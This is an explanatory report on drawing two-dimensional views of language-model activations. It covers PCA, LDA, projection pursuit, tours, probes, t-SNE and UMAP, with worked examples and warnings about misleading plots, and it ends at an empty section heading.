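# Two-dimensional views of model representations that people can read

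## What a two-dimensional view of a representation is

A two-dimensional view of a representation is a scatter plot of numbers from inside a trained model. Each dot stands for one input, such as a sentence or a photograph, and its position depends on what the model computed for that input. Researchers draw these plots because a model turns every input into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which is too many for people to take in by reading.

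A researcher might run 2,000 sentences through a small language model. The model processes tokens (words or pieces of words) in a stack of layers, and each layer produces 768 numbers for every token. She picks one layer and copies out the 768 numbers at the last token of each sentence. This gives her a table with 2,000 rows and 768 columns, about 1.5 million numbers. From each row she computes two new numbers and uses them as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a dot. If she colours the questions red and the statements blue, she can look for a red region and a blue one. How much she can conclude about the table from the plot depends on how she reduced 768 numbers to two and on what she did to the table beforehand.

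### The table

Each row is a representation, which is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model computes for an input at a chosen place in the model. Papers also call these vectors "activations", "hidden states" or "latent states". The word "embedding" is more ambiguous. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016), which describes a Google tool for browsing such plots, uses it for the map from inputs to points in the original space, while *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the low-dimensional result.

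Before building the table, the researcher has to decide which vectors to include. A layer yields one vector per token, so M texts of L tokens give M × L vectors at that layer (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026). For example, 2,000 sentences of 20 tokens would fill 40,000 rows. The researcher can instead keep one token's vector per sentence or average the vectors of all its tokens. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave 85 short prompts to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and kept the vector at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins its answer. He recorded this vector at 35 depths, with 2,560 numbers at each. In a model that takes images, the researcher makes the same choice for patches of the picture.

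"One layer" is imprecise, because vectors can be recorded at several points within a layer. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded them at six points inside every block of GPT-2 and LLaMa, two older language models. Averaging the vectors over texts left only the differences between layers and between positions in the text, while averaging over positions removed any pattern tied to position. Two plots of the same layer can therefore look unrelated because of an averaging step that the caption may not mention.

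### Distance, direction and scale

Smilkov and colleagues point out that the columns of a representation don't usually have meanings such as age or weight, as columns in an ordinary table of measurements do. Researchers therefore look for meaning in the distances between rows and in directions through the space.

The usual distance between two rows x and y is Euclidean distance, √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (x₇₆₈ − y₇₆₈)²). A short distance means that the model computed nearly the same numbers for both inputs. It takes experiments to find out whether the inputs are also alike in a way that a person would care about. Many papers instead use cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x·y is the sum of the products x₁y₁ + … + x₇₆₈y₇₆₈ and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Cosine similarity depends on the directions of the two vectors but not on their lengths.

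A direction is a vector v of 768 numbers, and if v has length 1, the dot product x·v measures how far x lies along it. Smilkov and colleagues let the user build a direction by subtracting the average of one group of vectors from the average of another. In the running example, the average question minus the average statement gives a "question" direction. This direction may also capture other differences between the groups. For example, if the questions are shorter than the statements, it will partly track length.

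Distance and cosine similarity both add up contributions from all the columns, so one column can outweigh the rest. If two rows differ by 1 in each of 767 columns and by 100 in the 768th, the 768th column contributes 10,000 of the 10,767 in squared distance, or 93%. A plot designed to preserve distances will then mostly show that column.

This happens in practice. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined four language models from 2018 and 2019, all with 768 columns. In the final layer of one of them, XLNet, a single column averaged 180 while the others averaged about zero. When they deleted that column and recomputed the cosine similarities between random pairs of tokens, the new similarities accounted for under 3% of the variation in the original ones. Newer models can have more extreme values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations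 in Open Large Language Models*, found a value of 696,320 in Gemma-3-27b-it, in a vector whose median absolute entry was 31.2. In 20 of the 24 open models in their main analysis, at least one entry was both above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of its own vector. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these values occur in fixed columns, largely regardless of the input, which makes them easy to find.

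Not every plot shows one column with far larger values than the rest. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest column accounts for about 9% of the total variance on average, and between 1% and 17% across models. This is compatible with the result from Chen and colleagues, who searched about 19.5 million tokens for the largest single value. The variance figures come from 2,048 tokens per model and were calculated after subtracting each column's mean, which removes any value that is large but constant.

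Researchers have a few standard remedies. Centring subtracts each column's mean. Standardising also divides each column by its standard deviation, so all columns have the same spread. Scaling to unit length divides each row by its own length. Ning and colleagues also often dropped the first token of every text, because its vector was so long that it hid the structure among the others.

Lee's data show most clearly how much this matters. He plotted his 85 prompts using principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the axes along which the data vary most. At layer 12, the first axis held 92.2% of the variance, but it tracked vector length almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99995. After he scaled every vector to unit length, the first axis's share fell to 26.1%.

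These remedies have drawbacks. Standardising gives a column of noise the same weight as a column of signal, and scaling to unit length discards length, which may be of interest. But Timkey and van Schijndel have a good argument for standardising in the models they studied. They set columns to zero one at a time and found that the columns that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the model's predictions. Standardised vectors also agreed better with human judgments of word similarity.

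### Projection and view

A projection is the rule that maps each prepared row to a point with two coordinates. The simplest kind is linear, z = Wx, where x holds the 768 numbers, W is a matrix with 2 rows and 768 columns, and z is the pair of coordinates. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of the original numbers, and PCA is one way of choosing the weights. Since W has only two rows, x can change in at least 766 independent directions without moving the dot, so inputs that differ greatly in the table can land on the same spot. In *A Visual Interaction Framework for Dimensionality Reduction Based Data Exploration*, Cavallo and Demiralp (2018) make this point about projections in general.

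Many nonlinear methods have no such formula. They start with 2,000 dots in provisional positions and move them step by step to reduce a score that measures disagreement between the plot and the table. The two best known, t-SNE and UMAP, score how well the plot keeps neighbours together. De Bodt and colleagues prefer to call these methods "non-parametric", because a neural network can supply a formula that is also nonlinear. A researcher who has W can place the dot for a new sentence with one multiplication. Without a formula, the researcher needs an extra procedure or has to run the method again, and Cavallo and Demiralp warn that a rerun with one added item can rearrange the whole plot even though the similarities among the old items have not changed. Researchers can also fit a projection to the answers that people give when they look at candidate views.

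No rule for drawing points in two dimensions can always preserve all the distances between them. For example, 769 points can be equally far from one another in 768 dimensions, but only three can be on a sheet of paper. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) cites a much stronger result, that any method of drawing data in a small fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all inputs.

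The view is the picture the reader sees, including the dots, their colours, the labels and the axes. One projection can give many views, and the differences affect what the reader can see. For instance, if the software draws the larger class last, those dots may cover the smaller class.

### Probes, and three standards for a view

When a view doesn't show something, researchers can check whether the representation contains it. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from the representation. Lee's probe has the common form ŷ = σ(w·h + b), which multiplies the vector h by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the result into a probability between 0 and 1. He trained it to distinguish coherent statements from contradictory, paradoxical or otherwise puzzling ones, and tested it on families of statements that were not in the training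 data. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on the two classes, where chance is 0.5) was 0.69 at layer 12 and reached 0.79 at layer 18. The PCA plots of the same vectors showed no clean clusters for his four labels.

The study is small, and every coherent statement in it was a control sentence, so the probe may have picked up something about how Lee wrote the controls. Simple classifiers based on word counts scored near chance, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lee also notes that linear probing "establishes accessibility, not use", so even a perfect score would not show that the model uses the information.

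This report uses separate terms for three ways a picture can be good. A view is *faithful* if it preserves a stated property of the original space, such as which rows are nearest neighbours. A projection is *machine-usable* if a trained classifier can recover the label from the two coordinates. A view is *legible* if people can answer a stated question correctly from it. Lee's probe took all 2,560 numbers as input, so its success does not show that any two-dimensional projection of them is machine-usable.

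A classifier can recover a label from a dot's position even when a person can't see the pattern. If questions and statements occupy alternate squares of a very fine checkerboard, for example, a person sees only an even mixture. If all the questions are instead scattered at random over the left half of the page and all the statements over the right, both a person and a classifier can tell which class a dot belongs to, but the dot's neighbours on the page have nothing to do with its neighbours in the table.

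A view can look crisp without being legible in this sense. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes criticism of a large American genome study that plotted its volunteers' genomes with UMAP and coloured the dots by self-reported race. The clusters look well defined but are an artefact of the method. A reader who confidently counts them and takes the count as a fact about human genomes is wrong.

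### What readers want to know

People use these plots to answer a fairly small set of questions, most often whether the dots form groups. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) collected the tasks in 51 papers and kept the four most frequent: find the clusters, say which cluster a dot belongs to, find the cluster nearest to a given one, and find the densest cluster. A related question is whether two known classes lie apart, as with the red and blue dots above. *DumbleDR* (2021) summarises an earlier interview study in which analysts described checking or naming clusters, matching clusters with classes, and trying to name the new axes.

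A reader can also look for order, such as whether the dots for the numbers one to twenty form a line or the dots for the months form a ring. Ning and colleagues found a shape of this sort in GPT-2, where the vectors for successive positions in a text trace a helix.

*Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) distinguishes data outliers, which are in effect clusters of one, from class outliers, which are items with the wrong label. A stray dot in the plot is weak evidence of either. *DimBridge* (2024) notes that it is hard to tell from the plot alone whether an apparent outlier is an outlier in the data.

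To test readers, such interests have to become questions with a right answer. The 2017 study asked its participants "How many clusters can you count?" and whether two highlighted sets of dots belong to the same cluster. The right answers have to come from the original data, because the picture itself is being tested.

Some common plots are unreliable for some common tasks. Finding the nearest cluster is among the four most frequent tasks, but de Bodt and colleagues warn that in plots from neighbour-based methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, the gaps between clusters do not indicate the gaps in the original space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. It found that misinterpretation of the plots was widespread and that reading meaning into the gaps between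 clusters was a common mistake. De Bodt and colleagues advise treating whatever a plot suggests as a hypothesis and testing it separately.

Whether a view is good therefore depends on what it is for. De Bodt and colleagues used several methods to plot gene measurements from 20,300 cells in laboratory-grown primate brain tissue, with samples aged from 0 to 120 days. The t-SNE and UMAP plots showed distinct clusters but not the continuous course of development. With Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that works from a graph of nearest neighbours, the first axis followed developmental time. Someone looking for distinct groups of cells would therefore want the t-SNE or UMAP plot, while someone studying the order in which the cells develop would want the Laplacian eigenmaps plot.

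## Choosing two axes: linear projections

To draw a linear view of her 2,000 sentences, the researcher has to choose two directions in the 768-dimensional space. These directions become the rows of the matrix W and determine the position of every dot. She can choose the directions with the most spread, the ones that best separate questions from statements, or the ones that give an unusual-looking picture, or she can set them by hand. These choices often produce very different views of the same table.

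### Principal component analysis

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) define the first principal component as the unit-length direction that captures the most variance. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance.

To find them, the researcher centres the table to get X̂, which has n = 2,000 rows, and computes the 768 × 768 covariance matrix S = X̂ᵀX̂ / n. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the columns, and its other entries are the covariances between pairs of columns. The variance along any unit-length direction v is vᵀSv.

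The eigenvectors of S are the directions v for which Sv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. S has 768 eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the variance along each one is its eigenvalue. Any other unit-length direction is a mixture a₁v₁ + … + a₇₆₈v₇₆₈ whose squared weights add up to 1, and its variance is a₁²λ₁ + … + a₇₆₈²λ₇₆₈. This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed the largest one. The first axis is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the second is the one with the next largest. The plot keeps a share (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + … + λ₇₆₈) of the variance.

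A direction with a lot of variance can be meaningful. For example, *Principal component and clustering analysis on molecular dynamics data* reports that applying PCA to snapshots of a moving molecule gives components that describe groups of atoms that shift together. But a high-variance direction may have nothing to do with the researcher's question.

Suppose a table has three independent columns, A, B and C, with variances 9, 4 and 1.25. Half the rows are questions and half are statements, and they differ only in column C, where the questions average +1 and the statements −1. Within each class, C follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, so its total variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Because the columns are independent, each eigenvector lies along one column. PCA keeps A and B, which hold 13 of the 14.25 units of variance, or 91%.

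A and B carry no information about the class, so projecting onto them mixes the red and blue dots completely, and even the best classifier of the projected points is right only half the time. With column C alone, the rule "question if above zero" is about 97.7% accurate, because it fails only when a value is at least two standard deviations from its class mean, toward the other class.

Standardising the columns doesn't solve the problem. It gives all three a variance of 1, so no direction has more variance than any other, and in a real sample small chance differences determine which ones PCA keeps. The researcher can also look at components beyond the first two. Smilkov and colleagues' Embedding Projector computes ten and lets the user plot any two or three of them. In this example column C would appear as the third component, but in a table with 768 columns the relevant component may come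 much later.

### Linear discriminant analysis

If the rows have labels, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can use them. It splits the covariance matrix into two parts, S = S_w + S_b. The within-class scatter S_w is the average of (x − m_c)(x − m_c)ᵀ over all rows, where m_c is the mean of the row's own class. The between-class scatter S_b is the average of (m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ, where m is the overall mean. LDA chooses the direction v that maximises the ratio

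J(v) = vᵀS_b v / vᵀS_w v.

The ratio is large when the class means lie far apart along v and each class is compact. In the example, J is 0 along A and B, and 1/0.25 = 4 along C, so LDA chooses C.

With two classes, the solution is v = S_w⁻¹(m₁ − m₂), up to its length. LDA gives only this one axis because two means lie on a single line, so any further axis would score 0. In general, k classes give at most k − 1 axes. A researcher who compares questions with statements therefore needs another way to choose the second axis. One option is to remove the LDA direction from the data and use the first principal component of what is left. The caption should say which axis is which, because only the LDA axis is fitted to the labels.

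### Projection pursuit

Projection pursuit is a more general method in which the researcher picks an index, a formula that scores any set of projected points, and a computer searches for the projection with the best score. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data* (2019) writes this as finding the matrix A that maximises or minimises the index Q(Z), where Z = AX is the projection of the data X. If Q is the variance along a unit-length direction, the result is PCA. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, trace the idea to Joseph Kruskal's work around 1970 and to a 1974 paper by Jerome Friedman and John Tukey. In interactive versions, a person's feedback steers the search.

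Many indices give higher scores to projections that are further from a normal distribution. A projected coordinate is a weighted sum of many columns, and such sums tend to be close to normally distributed. According to *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008), most one-dimensional projections of many high-dimensional vectors are close to normal if the vectors have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another, whatever other structure the data has. A bell-shaped projection is therefore weak evidence about the data, and a projection with two peaks is more worth examining.

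One common index is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised values. It is 3 for a normal distribution and lower for one with two equal, well-separated humps. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) credits Peña and Prieto (2001) with searching for minimum kurtosis to separate mixed groups. If A and B in the example are normal, the three criteria give these scores:

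| Column | Variance | Between-class over within-class variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1.25 | 4 | 1.72 |

Any direction that mixes C with A or B has a kurtosis between 1.72 and 3, so the search ends at C. It finds this column, which separates the classes, without using any labels.

Noise also has unusual projections. Huang and colleagues explain that when the points vastly outnumber the dimensions, all projections of Gaussian noise look Gaussian. When the two numbers are comparable, as with 2,000 rows and 768 columns, some projections look different. With fewer rows than columns, the researcher can produce any picture, as long as no row is an exact linear combination of the others. For 500 sentences, she could choose any horizontal position for each dot and solve 500 equations for the 768 weights that put the dots there. *Lifting the curse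 from high-dimensional data*, which combines projection pursuit with clustering for biological data, also lists the large number of candidate projections as a challenge.

Huang and colleagues work out which one-dimensional shapes a broad class of algorithms can find in normal noise, and treat any other shape as a sign of structure. Their result concerns the limit of very large tables. In practice, the researcher can repeat her search on normal noise with the same number of rows and the same covariance matrix, and see whether it finds a view that scores just as well. She can also search a smaller space, such as the first 20 principal components. This makes an accidental find less likely, but it may discard the equivalent of column C.

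### Tours

A tour is an animation of many projections. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) writes the projection at time t as Y_t = XA_t, where X is the table with p columns and A_t is a p × 2 matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The software moves smoothly from one A_t to the next, so the viewer can follow individual dots.

In the grand tour, which Daniel Asimov introduced in 1985, the software picks the directions at random. Given enough time, the animation comes close to every possible view. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) notes that this can take a very long time, and restricts its tours to the space spanned by one direction for each class. A guided tour instead moves towards projections with a high projection pursuit score, and a manual tour lets the user control the projection.

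*Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (2020) applied the technique to small image classifiers, whose last layer gives ten numbers for each image, the model's confidence in each class. A model trained on handwritten digits failed on the digit 1 until the 14th pass through its training data and on the digit 7 until the 21st. In a fixed linear projection, where each dot is an image, the dots for each of these digits visibly moved to their own corner at the corresponding pass. These changes were hard to spot in t-SNE and UMAP plots because all the dots moved a great deal between passes, even when only one digit had changed substantially.

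PCA was not much use on this layer because the first two components each captured hardly more variance than the third. The same happens in an idealised case where ten classes are equally common and the model is fully confident and correct. The points then sit at ten equidistant corners, so nine eigenvalues are equal and any two of the corresponding axes hold only 2/9 (22%) of the variance.

Tours can also help check patterns that appear in another plot. *dtour* (2026), which presents a tour program for large datasets, compares a UMAP plot of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains with a tour through pairs of the first eight principal components. One cell type, from the choroid plexus, formed two distant clusters in the UMAP plot but stayed together throughout the tour. Blood cells formed an isolated cluster in the UMAP plot but were not comparably separated in the tour. *dtour* treats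 such contrasts as a way to distinguish real structure from artefacts.

The blood cell case is weaker than it looks, because groups can overlap in every view of a short tour and still be separate in the full space. For example, if two groups differ by one standard deviation in each of eight independent, normally distributed columns, the best classifier labels 76% of points correctly using any two columns and 92% using all eight.

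### Axes set by hand

A researcher who already has a contrast in mind can use the difference between two group averages as an axis. In the Embedding Projector, the user picks the two groups by typing search strings. Smilkov and colleagues found a surprisingly regular relationship, in a set of short email replies, between phrases ending in full stops and phrases ending in exclamation marks.

A probe's weight vector w can also serve as an axis. The probe's decision depends on w·h + b, so if w is the horizontal axis, the probe's decision boundary is a vertical line. Both kinds of axis are common in work on language models.

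A probe's direction can differ widely from the difference between class means. Suppose column P equals +1 for questions and −1 for statements, plus normal noise with standard deviation 3. Column Q contains the same noise plus its own normal error with standard deviation 0.5, but no class difference. The difference between the means points along P, and classifying by P alone gives 63% accuracy. Subtracting Q from P cancels the shared noise and raises accuracy to 97.7%. A good probe will therefore find a direction close to P − Q, with nearly as much weight on Q as on P, even though Q alone carries no information about the class. Although the probe's axis separates the classes better, the difference between the means is a better axis for showing how they differ on average.

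Two axes chosen by hand may not be at right angles in the original space, even though the plot draws them that way. If the data have equal variance in all directions, the correlation between the two coordinates equals the cosine of the angle between the axes. Two directions with a cosine of 0.8 will therefore produce a diagonal streak from pure noise. The researcher can avoid this by subtracting from the second direction its component along the first.

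Users can also set axes by dragging them. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* gives each class a handle on the screen. If the model gives an image equal probability of belonging to two classes, the image's dot lands halfway between their handles. With a model trained on pictures of clothing, the dots for sandals, sneakers and ankle boots lay mostly along the edges of a triangle, so the model usually confused only two of the three at a time. The dots for pullovers, coats and shirts filled the inside of their triangle, so the model confused all three at once. *dtour* offers similar handles, and its demonstration used nine protein measurements of immune cells. Handles work well when there are only nine or ten columns and each has a meaning, but less well for a representation with 768 unnamed columns.

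### What scientists use

Cashman and colleagues measured how often scientists use dimensionality reduction methods by counting citations in 21,249 papers from outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the three most cited methods. t-SNE ranked among the top three in 18 of 20 fields and PCA in 16, but UMAP did so only in biology and medicine.

They then read their sample of 71 papers and found that PCA was "overwhelmingly the most common technique". This is compatible with the citation counts, which probably understate the use of PCA because, as Cashman and colleagues note, researchers may stop citing a method once it is well known.

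Nonlinear methods were more common in biology and chemistry, where the data had more columns. Among papers that reported the number of columns, the average was 2,186 in biology and 751 in chemistry, compared with 19 in business and 12 in physics. A representation with 768 columns is closer to the chemistry data, so the popularity of PCA in business and physics is a weak reason to choose it for a language model.

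Across all methods, 46 of the 71 papers compared clusters, 34 gave a meaning to axes or regions of the plot, and 29 compared the positions of the dots with another variable. Papers often used PCA to find clusters, although earlier research had found t-SNE and UMAP better suited to that. Cashman and colleagues suggest that scientists like linear methods because they can draw some conclusions from distances, directions and axes, and because standard software makes the results easy to reproduce.

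The most common workflow was to confirm something the researchers already expected. In one of the physics papers, researchers measured honeys with an electronic "tongue" and plotted the results with PCA. They took the separation between honeys from different flowers as evidence that the device could identify which flower a honey came from.

### Three ways to be misled

Using a plot as a test in this way can hide a real difference. One of the chemistry papers reported that PCA could not clearly distinguish three species of turmeric and its relatives, while a method that used the species labels could. This may be a real case of the three-column example. A linear projection onto perpendicular axes of unit length can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it. A gap in a PCA plot is therefore also a gap in the table, while an overlap may come from the projection alone.

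The check is to train a probe on all the columns and test it on rows left out of training. Cashman and colleagues also suggest using a classifier on the full data for this purpose. In the three-column example, such a classifier would reach about 97.7% accuracy where the plot shows a mixture.

The opposite error occurs when someone fits an axis to labels using many columns and few rows. Huang and colleagues cite a result from the 1960s about random points in N dimensions. When N is large, some plane through the origin almost certainly has all the points on one side if there are fewer than 2N points, and almost certainly none does if there are more. Flipping a random point to the opposite side of the origin leaves its distribution unchanged, so the same threshold applies to separating two classes with random labels. With 768 columns, the threshold is 1,536 rows. Lee had 85 prompts with 2,560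 numbers each, so only his probe's score on unseen statements is meaningful evidence.

The problem remains even with more rows than the threshold. For normally distributed data with p columns, n rows and labels assigned by coin flip, LDA correctly classifies a share of roughly Φ(√(p/(n − p))) of its training rows, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. For 768 columns and 2,000 rows, this is between 78% and 79%, so the plot would show two shifted clouds even though the two classes don't differ.

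Two checks expose this. The researcher can fit the axis on some of the rows and draw only the held-out rows, since the same W applies to them. With random labels, the held-out clouds will coincide. She can also shuffle the labels among the rows, refit the axis and record how well it separates the shuffled classes. If she does this 100 times, the real labels should give a clearer separation than nearly all the shuffled ones. Each repetition has to include any earlier step that used the labels, such as choosing the layer with the best separation. If the questions in the table really are shorter, neither check will reveal that the axis tracks sentence length.

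Rows that come in a sequence, such as successive tokens in a text or successive versions of a model during training, need a different check. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) studies a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step (x_t = x_{t−1} + ξ_t). It shows that for a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than steps, the position along the k-th principal component is proportional to cos(πkt/n), where n is the number of steps. This is a smooth wave, even though the steps are random and independent. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the first two components is a parabola.

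The waves arise because positions close in time share most of their steps. The largest differences are therefore between early and late positions, so the first component changes slowly from one end of the walk to the other. Each later component must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so it oscillates faster. The k-th component accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61% for the first and 15% for the second. A two-dimensional plot of a walk with no structure would therefore keep 76% of the variance, which readers could easily mistake for evidence of structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with the predicted curves.

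Researchers have used PCA to draw the path of a network's weights during training, and found that two components held most of the variance. For a linear model and for ResNet-50, a large image classifier, the variance was distributed across the components much as it is in a random walk with drift. A smooth curve and a high share of variance are therefore weak evidence that training follows a simple path. But a plain random walk would not explain every regular shape. A helix with several turns needs two coordinates that oscillate at the same frequency, and the components of a plain random walk all oscillate at different frequencies.

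To make the comparison, the researcher can take the differences between successive rows, flip the sign of each at random, compute their running sum and run PCA on the result. If the real sequence has an overall drift, she can shuffle the order of the differences instead, which keeps the start and end points the same. If the resulting curve and shares of variance closely resemble the originals, the original plot shows little beyond the similarity of neighbouring rows.

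## Drawing neighbourhoods: t-SNE and UMAP

If the 2,000 sentences cover thirty topics, two weighted sums will rarely separate all thirty. t-SNE and UMAP instead move the dots until, as far as possible, sentences that are neighbours in the table are also neighbours in the plot.

De Bodt and colleagues used PCA, t-SNE and UMAP to plot 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. The first two principal components held only 6.6% of the variance, and the PCA plot was a blur. The t-SNE and UMAP plots showed separate groups for recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. The colouring makes these groups look more convincing than they should, because the colours come from clusters that an algorithm found in the UMAP plot itself.

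### t-SNE step by step

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding as a revision of an earlier method called SNE. The first step turns distances into probabilities. For rows x_i and x_j,

p_{j|i} = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

If we draw a neighbour for row i at random, p_{j|i} is the probability of drawing row j. The weights for the draw fall off along a normal curve centred on x_i with width σ_i, and p_{i|i} is 0.

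Suppose row i has only two other rows near it, at squared distances 1 and 4, and 2σ_i² = 1. The weights are e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.386, gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The second row is twice as far away as the first, and its probability is about a twentieth as large.

The researcher chooses one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the width σ_i that gives each row that perplexity. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σ_j p_{j|i} log₂ p_{j|i} is the entropy of the row's probabilities in bits. It works as a smooth count of neighbours, so ten equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 10. In the small example it is 1.21, because nearly all the probability falls on one row. Widening the curve to 2σ_i² = 3 changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 and raises the perplexity to 1.79. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical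 values.

The second step makes the probabilities symmetric by setting p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2n, where n is the number of rows. An outlier may be an unlikely neighbour for every other row, but its own probabilities still add up to 1, so it keeps some influence on the plot.

The third step defines matching probabilities for the dots. If y_i is the position of dot i on the page,

q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹,

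where the sum runs over all pairs of different dots. The curve 1/(1 + d²) comes from Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". It has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly at large distances. At d = 5 it is still 0.038, while the normal curve exp(−d²) is about 10⁻¹¹.

The last step moves the dots to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities:

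C = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

C is zero when every q_ij equals p_ij. It penalises some mistakes much more than others. If two neighbours are drawn too far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to C. If two distant points are drawn too close together, with those values reversed, the pair's own term is -0.02. The second mistake still raises C indirectly, because the q_ij add up to 1 and a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others. Minimising C therefore gives more weight to keeping neighbours together than to keeping distant points apart.

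In the basic version of each update, dot i moves in proportion to

Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_j − y_i) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²).

Dots that are too far apart for their p_ij attract each other, and dots that are too close repel. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 updates and multiplied every p_ij by 4 for the first 50, a trick they call early exaggeration. This pulls each natural group into a tight clump and leaves empty space, so the clumps can move past one another before the plot settles.

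### Crowding, and what the heavy tail does about it

SNE used a normal curve on the page as well as in the table, and its plots tended to bunch up in the middle. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. If the rows fill a ten-dimensional region evenly, the number within distance r of a given row grows as r¹⁰, so for every row within distance 1 there are 1,023 between distances 1 and 2. On a page, the ring between radius 1 and radius 2 has only three times the area of the disc inside it. If the close neighbours are drawn at their correct distances, the others have to extend out to radius 32 to have the same density.

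In SNE, each dot that has to sit too far out exerts a slight inward pull. The combined pull of so many dots draws the plot towards its centre and closes the gaps between groups.

The small example shows how the heavy tail helps. The two probabilities have a ratio of about 20 to 1. If the nearer dot is at distance 1 on the page, a normal curve exp(−d²) reproduces this ratio with the other dot at distance 2, as in the table, while the curve 1/(1 + d²) needs a distance of 6.3. (This ignores the symmetrising step and all the other dots.) A moderately distant row can therefore sit far out on the page without being pulled back, which means the plot stretches moderate distances by design.

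Van der Maaten and Hinton tried a variant of t-SNE on images of handwritten digits. It plotted 6,000 images but used all 60,000 to compute the similarities. A classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% on the two plotted coordinates. The classes were also visibly well separated in the plot.

### UMAP step by step

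UMAP stands for uniform manifold approximation and projection. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive it from topology and category theory, but the program can be described as drawing a weighted graph.

It first finds the k nearest neighbours of each row, where k is the setting n_neighbors, and draws an edge to each. The edge from row i to its neighbour j has weight

w_{i→j} = exp(−max(0, d(x_i, x_j) − ρ_i) / σ_i),

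where d is the distance in the table and ρ_i is the distance to the nearest neighbour, which always gets weight 1. The program chooses σ_i so that the weights from each row add up to log₂ k, or 4 when k is 16. All rows beyond the k-th get weight 0. If two rows have edges in both directions with weights a and b, the program merges them into one edge of weight a + b − ab. Weights of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.95.

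On the page, the similarity of two dots at distance d is v = 1/(1 + a·d^(2b)), where a and b are now constants that set the shape of the curve. With a = b = 1, this is the curve from t-SNE. The program goes through the edges many times and selects each with a probability equal to its weight. When it selects an edge, it pulls its two dots together, then picks a few other dots at random and pushes one end of the edge away from them. The steps shrink to zero over the run.

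McInnes and colleagues intended this sampling to be a fast way to minimise a score that compares w with v for every pair, but it doesn't quite do that. In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) calculated the average effect of the random pushes and found far less repulsion than in the published score. By their formula, with 2,000 rows, k = 16 and five random dots per pull, an unconnected pair repels with a weight of about 0.01, compared with 1 in the score.

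Because UMAP's repulsion is weak, thin threads in its plots may be broad bands in the data. When Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on a ring of points that was already two-dimensional, the band shrank almost to a line. They also inverted the edge weights in a set of roundworm cells, making strong edges weak, and got much the same plot. Which points are neighbours seems to matter more than the exact weights or the theory behind them.

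t-SNE and UMAP are closer relatives than their derivations suggest. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main difference is that UMAP has stronger attraction, which makes its clusters more compact. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work in which changing the exaggeration factor in t-SNE produced a range of plots that included UMAP's. In the Wikipedia plots, UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out subtopics such as individual countries. Speed used to favour UMAP, which took 87 seconds on 70,000 digits in 2018 against 1,450 for a standard t-SNE program, but *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) describes modern versions as comparable.

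### What the settings do to the picture

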